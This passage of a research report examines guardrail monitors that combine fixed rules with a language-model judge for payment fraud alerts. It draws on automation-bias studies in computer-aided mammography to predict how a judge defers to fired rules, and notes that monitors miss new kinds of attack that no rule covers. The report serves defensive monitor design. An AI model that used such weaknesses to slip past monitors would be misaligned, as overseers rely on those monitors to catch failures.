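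Wu added this check after the monitor wrongly flagged an intact report as cut off. The monitor's sample contained only the first 2,000 characters of the report and ended in the middle of a word.

The check reduces false positives caused by invented evidence but increases false negatives. It discards a correct verdict if the judge misquotes its only piece of evidence by one word. It is also unsuited to omissions, since a judge can't quote a supplier lookup that never happened. Wu accepts that the check lowers recall but gives no figure for the loss. Kumar and colleagues' test of numbered citations suggests that the loss can be small, but their judge only had to name a sentence, not reproduce it exactly.

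A matching quotation doesn't prove that the verdict is right. A judge could quote "today" accurately from the pump invoice and still be wrong to call the payment fraudulent. Because the check applies only to accusations, it also makes the judge more lenient overall. A designer who worries more about false negatives could reverse it and require a verified quotation before the judge may dismiss an alert. The judge would then have to quote the contract's same-day clause to release the pump payment.

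As in other alert-review systems, the rules limit the recall of Wu's monitor. In offline tests, they caught all six known failures, as expected, since Wu had written the rules from past incidents. They flagged none of the four sound reports and missed all four failures of a new kind. By default, the judge would not have read those four failures, although the monitor has an option to run it on every report. Wu has not measured whether the judge would have caught them.

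The live results are inconclusive because no rule fired and the monitor flagged nothing over 12 days in which the monitor's verdicts could trigger alerts. Wu correctly reports the monitor's precision as undefined rather than 100%. The paper also doesn't specify whether the judge's prompt names the rule that fired, although the judge can infer that a rule fired if its instructions explain when it runs.

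One fault Wu found in the monitor was how it combined the rules and the judge. When the judge rejected a rule's alarm, the software attached the judge's confidence to the alarm, so a judge that was 90% confident that a report was clean appeared to be 90% confident that the report was false. A human reviewer who relied on that number would have trusted the alarm most when the judge was most confident that the alarm was wrong.

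## Studies of people shown automated alarms

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography. The software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A guardrail that shows its judge which rules fired divides the work in the same way.

This evidence is indirect because people and language models may respond to alarms differently. A radiologist gets tired, can look at only one part of an image at a time, and learns during a session how often the software is right. A language-model judge usually starts afresh with each case and receives the whole prompt at once, though it can still fail to use some of it. The human studies are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test on a judge than for predicting the size of any effect.

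### Mammograms read with and without marks

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that US radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had recalled 85.3% of the women with cancer when they used CAD and 87.3% when they didn't. (Radiologists call this share sensitivity, but this report uses "detection rate" to avoid confusion with d′.) The false-positive rate was 8.4% with CAD and 8.6% without. Both differences could be due to chance, so the study found no evidence that CAD helped.

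The result was worse for the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their detection rate was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, and their false positive rate was 9.3% with CAD and 10.4% without it. They therefore recalled a smaller share of women both with and without cancer when they used CAD, and d′ calculated from these rates falls from about 2.5 to 2.3. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup. The mammograms were also not assigned at random, and these radiologists read only 12% of theirs without CAD.

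False marks may explain why the software helped so little. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD would reveal one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

The earlier *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) also found no gain in detection. According to NEJM Clinician, the study covered 1.6 million mammograms, and false positives rose from 8.1% to 8.6% at the centres that adopted CAD.

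A smaller experiment is a clear example of alarms changing radiologists' threshold for recalling women but not their ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed. With CAD, their detection rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and their false-positive rate from 16.9% to 23.9%. These rates give a d′ of 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The software had marked 82% of the healthy cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer, yet all 19 radiologists recalled more women with CAD.

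### Cancers the software failed to mark

Average results can hide opposite effects on different cases. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 cases chosen to show what happens when the software is wrong. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking the wrong place or by marking nothing. Twenty readers saw its output, and 19 others read the same cases without it.

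| Cases | What the software did | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers | Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers | Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers | Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy | Marked something | 8% | 13% |
| 18 healthy | Marked nothing | 6% | 12% |

The readers seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance. When the computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked nothing, they missed many more cancers and recalled fewer healthy women than readers without CAD. Even after Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, readers detected 33% of unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

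Some of the difference may come from who the readers were, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them to the two groups at random. The group with CAD also recalled fewer of the cancers that CAD marked correctly, which missing marks can't explain, although that gap could be due to chance. But the gap was larger for unmarked cancers, at 25 percentage points compared with 9 for marked ones.

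The readers also had reason to trust the software. They had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. A guardrail team could make the same mistake when a new kind of attack appears that no rule covers, because the prompts would look cleaner.

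Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal groups by having the same radiologists read each case with and without CAD. Patient Care reports that 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, and found 62% and 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year with and without CAD, respectively. Although the average barely changed, Lehman and colleagues note that the radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them.

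The problem persists with newer software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment from July 2026 in which ten readers judged 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the median false positive rate fell from 79% to 61%. Liu and Gao's models showed the same asymmetry. The sample was small, and every reader used the tool in the second round, so practice may have affected the results.

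Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which the absence of a mark could cause misses. The reader may search an unmarked image less carefully, or may notice something ambiguous and decide that it must be harmless because the software did not mark it. Eye-tracking in the 2026 experiment gives only modest support to the first explanation. On the cancers the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, a drop of 6%, while detection fell by almost half. Each fixation was also slightly shorter with the tool, but AuntMinnie links this to the missed cancers, while the conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), links it to the false alarms.

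The second explanation is more worrying for guardrails because it doesn't depend on tiredness or eyesight. A language-model judge could identify the new bank account on the 9,500-euro invoice and still conclude that the rules would have fired if the account mattered.

People follow complete verdicts as well as marks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, radiologists saw a category on a standard scale of suspicion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the category was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists chose the right one in 24.8% of cases and very experienced ones in 45.5%, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Both groups did better when the category was right, which shows how closely they followed it but not how they would have done without it.

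### A randomised trial that used the score twice

The strongest evidence in favour of AI support comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The AI system scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

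Detection was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). False positives were 1.5% in both groups, which indicates that AI support improved discrimination and did not just lower the threshold.

But the trial can't show whether the marks helped, because the Swedish system, like FinHarness, used its score both to choose who would judge a case and to inform them, and no group of women was screened with only one of those uses. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram, however low its score, which is a safeguard that many guardrails lack.

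Selecting cases by score might affect the reader even if the score stays hidden. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting concentrates cancers in some reading lists, which may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. A judge that reads each case separately can't detect such a concentration, but it could be affected similarly if the prompt mentions that another component escalated the case.

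### Graded alarms, and combining by formula

In theory, a graded alarm is more useful than a plain one because it separates strong evidence from weak. Bartlett and McCarley tested this by asking volunteers to decide whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. A computer aid gave its answer first, and the volunteers knew that it was right 93% of the time. In one experiment, the aid gave a colour and a number, such as "Orange 2.14", with higher numbers for stronger evidence. In another, it gave only the colour.

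The numbers made no detectable difference. The aid raised the volunteers' d′ by 0.48 with the numbers and by 0.55 without them. When Bartlett and McCarley repeated the graded version and awarded points for correct answers, the gain was 0.58. Several other experiments that Bartlett and McCarley cite found that people did better with graded alarms, for example with four levels of urgency, but others found no benefit.

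The volunteers may have ignored the numbers because nobody explained how to read them. They knew that 2.14 was stronger than 1.5, but not how much more often the aid was right at 2.14. A judge that reads "amount over limit (0.40)" also doesn't know how much more often the detector is right at that score than at a lower one.

The larger finding concerns how badly people combined the aid's answer with their own. These are approximate error rates for the first experiment, calculated from its published hit and false-alarm rates and the aid's known accuracy:

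| Who decides | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Volunteer alone | 16% |
| Volunteer who sees the graded aid | 10% |
| Aid alone | 7% |
| Best possible formula | 4% |

The volunteers would have made fewer mistakes by copying the aid every time. A formula that gave equal weight to the volunteer's evidence and the aid's would also have come close to the best result. Bartlett and McCarley calculated what such formulas would achieve but did not run them, because a formula would need the strength of the volunteer's evidence as a number. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people used an aid similarly inefficiently when comparing faces, so the problem isn't limited to coloured dots.

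These results favour combining scores outside the judge's prompt only when the detector resembles the aid, which was more accurate than the volunteers and made errors unrelated to theirs. Guardrail rules often lack both advantages, and combining scores with a formula then helps much less.

### Deciding first

A designer can keep a person's judgement independent and still use the alarm by showing it only after the person has decided. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared several ways of timing the computer's marks. When the marks appeared together with the image, participants missed 26% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of the healthy cases. When participants had to ask for the marks, they missed 32% and raised false alarms on 17%, but they asked in only about a third of trials. In a second experiment, participants who searched the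 image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared with the image, with no increase in false alarms.

Forensic laboratories sometimes go further and reveal information in stages. An examiner might record the features of a fingerprint from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, and learn about other evidence later or not at all. This prevents the examiner from finding features in a blurred print only because the suspect has them. It also leaves a record of what changed at each stage. This process takes more work, and somebody has to decide which information is relevant, at the risk of withholding a fact the examiner needs.

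Telling people to examine the material before they see an automated aid's output may not be enough to keep them from relying on it. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, readers were told to study the X-rays before the software's output, but they recorded a decision only after seeing both. Bartlett and McCarley cite an experiment in which people relied on an aid about as much whether it came before or after the material. Recording a decision before seeing the output at least makes any later change visible.

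Some clinical studies record a decision before showing the alarms. Lehman and colleagues describe a design in which the radiologist records an unaided reading, then reviews the CAD marks and records a second reading. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), a prospective study of 21,349 mammograms, CAD added eight cancers to the 105 that radiologists had detected, and the recall rate rose to 10.77%. If readers may only add recalls at the second step, a missing mark can't make them drop a correct suspicion, but they also can't withdraw a false positive. The same is true of a judge that can only escalate.

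A language model needs two separate calls to decide before seeing the fired rules, because rules in the prompt can sway its answer. For the pump payment, the first call would contain the request, the contract and the supplier's record, and the second would add the fired rules and the first verdict. This roughly doubles the cost of judging, and the judge can still change a correct first verdict to a wrong one in the second call.

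Warning the judge that a detector can be wrong takes less compute than calling the judge a second time. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the software's drawbacks had no effect in the first experiment, but a stronger warning with more detailed instructions reduced over-reliance in the second.

### Predictions for judges

The human studies lead to several predictions, and researchers have tested some of them on language models.

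| Prediction for a judge | Tested on models? |
|---|---|
| An empty list of fired rules increases false negatives | Only indirectly, through Liu and Gao's false assurances |
| A specific false alarm seldom increases false positives | Yes, for code. Not for alarms that correctly describe a harmless case, such as a large payment |
| Alarms that fire on most cases raise detection and false positives together | Yes, for labels, in Shahriar and colleagues' tests. Not for the output of real rules |
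| Magnitudes add little to the names of the rules | Barely, and Kapetanovic and colleagues' results differed between two texts |
| A formula makes better use of a reliable, independent detector | Partly. Kumar and colleagues' results support it, but Yang's do not |
| Deciding first reduces false negatives | Once, with a small gain for one model in Liu and Gao's tests |
| A strong warning reduces deference | Yes, but the effect varies between models and tasks |

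The first prediction matters most for attacks that no rule covers. A team could easily test it by running the same judge, with and without the line "No rules fired", on harmful and harmless cases in which no rule fires.
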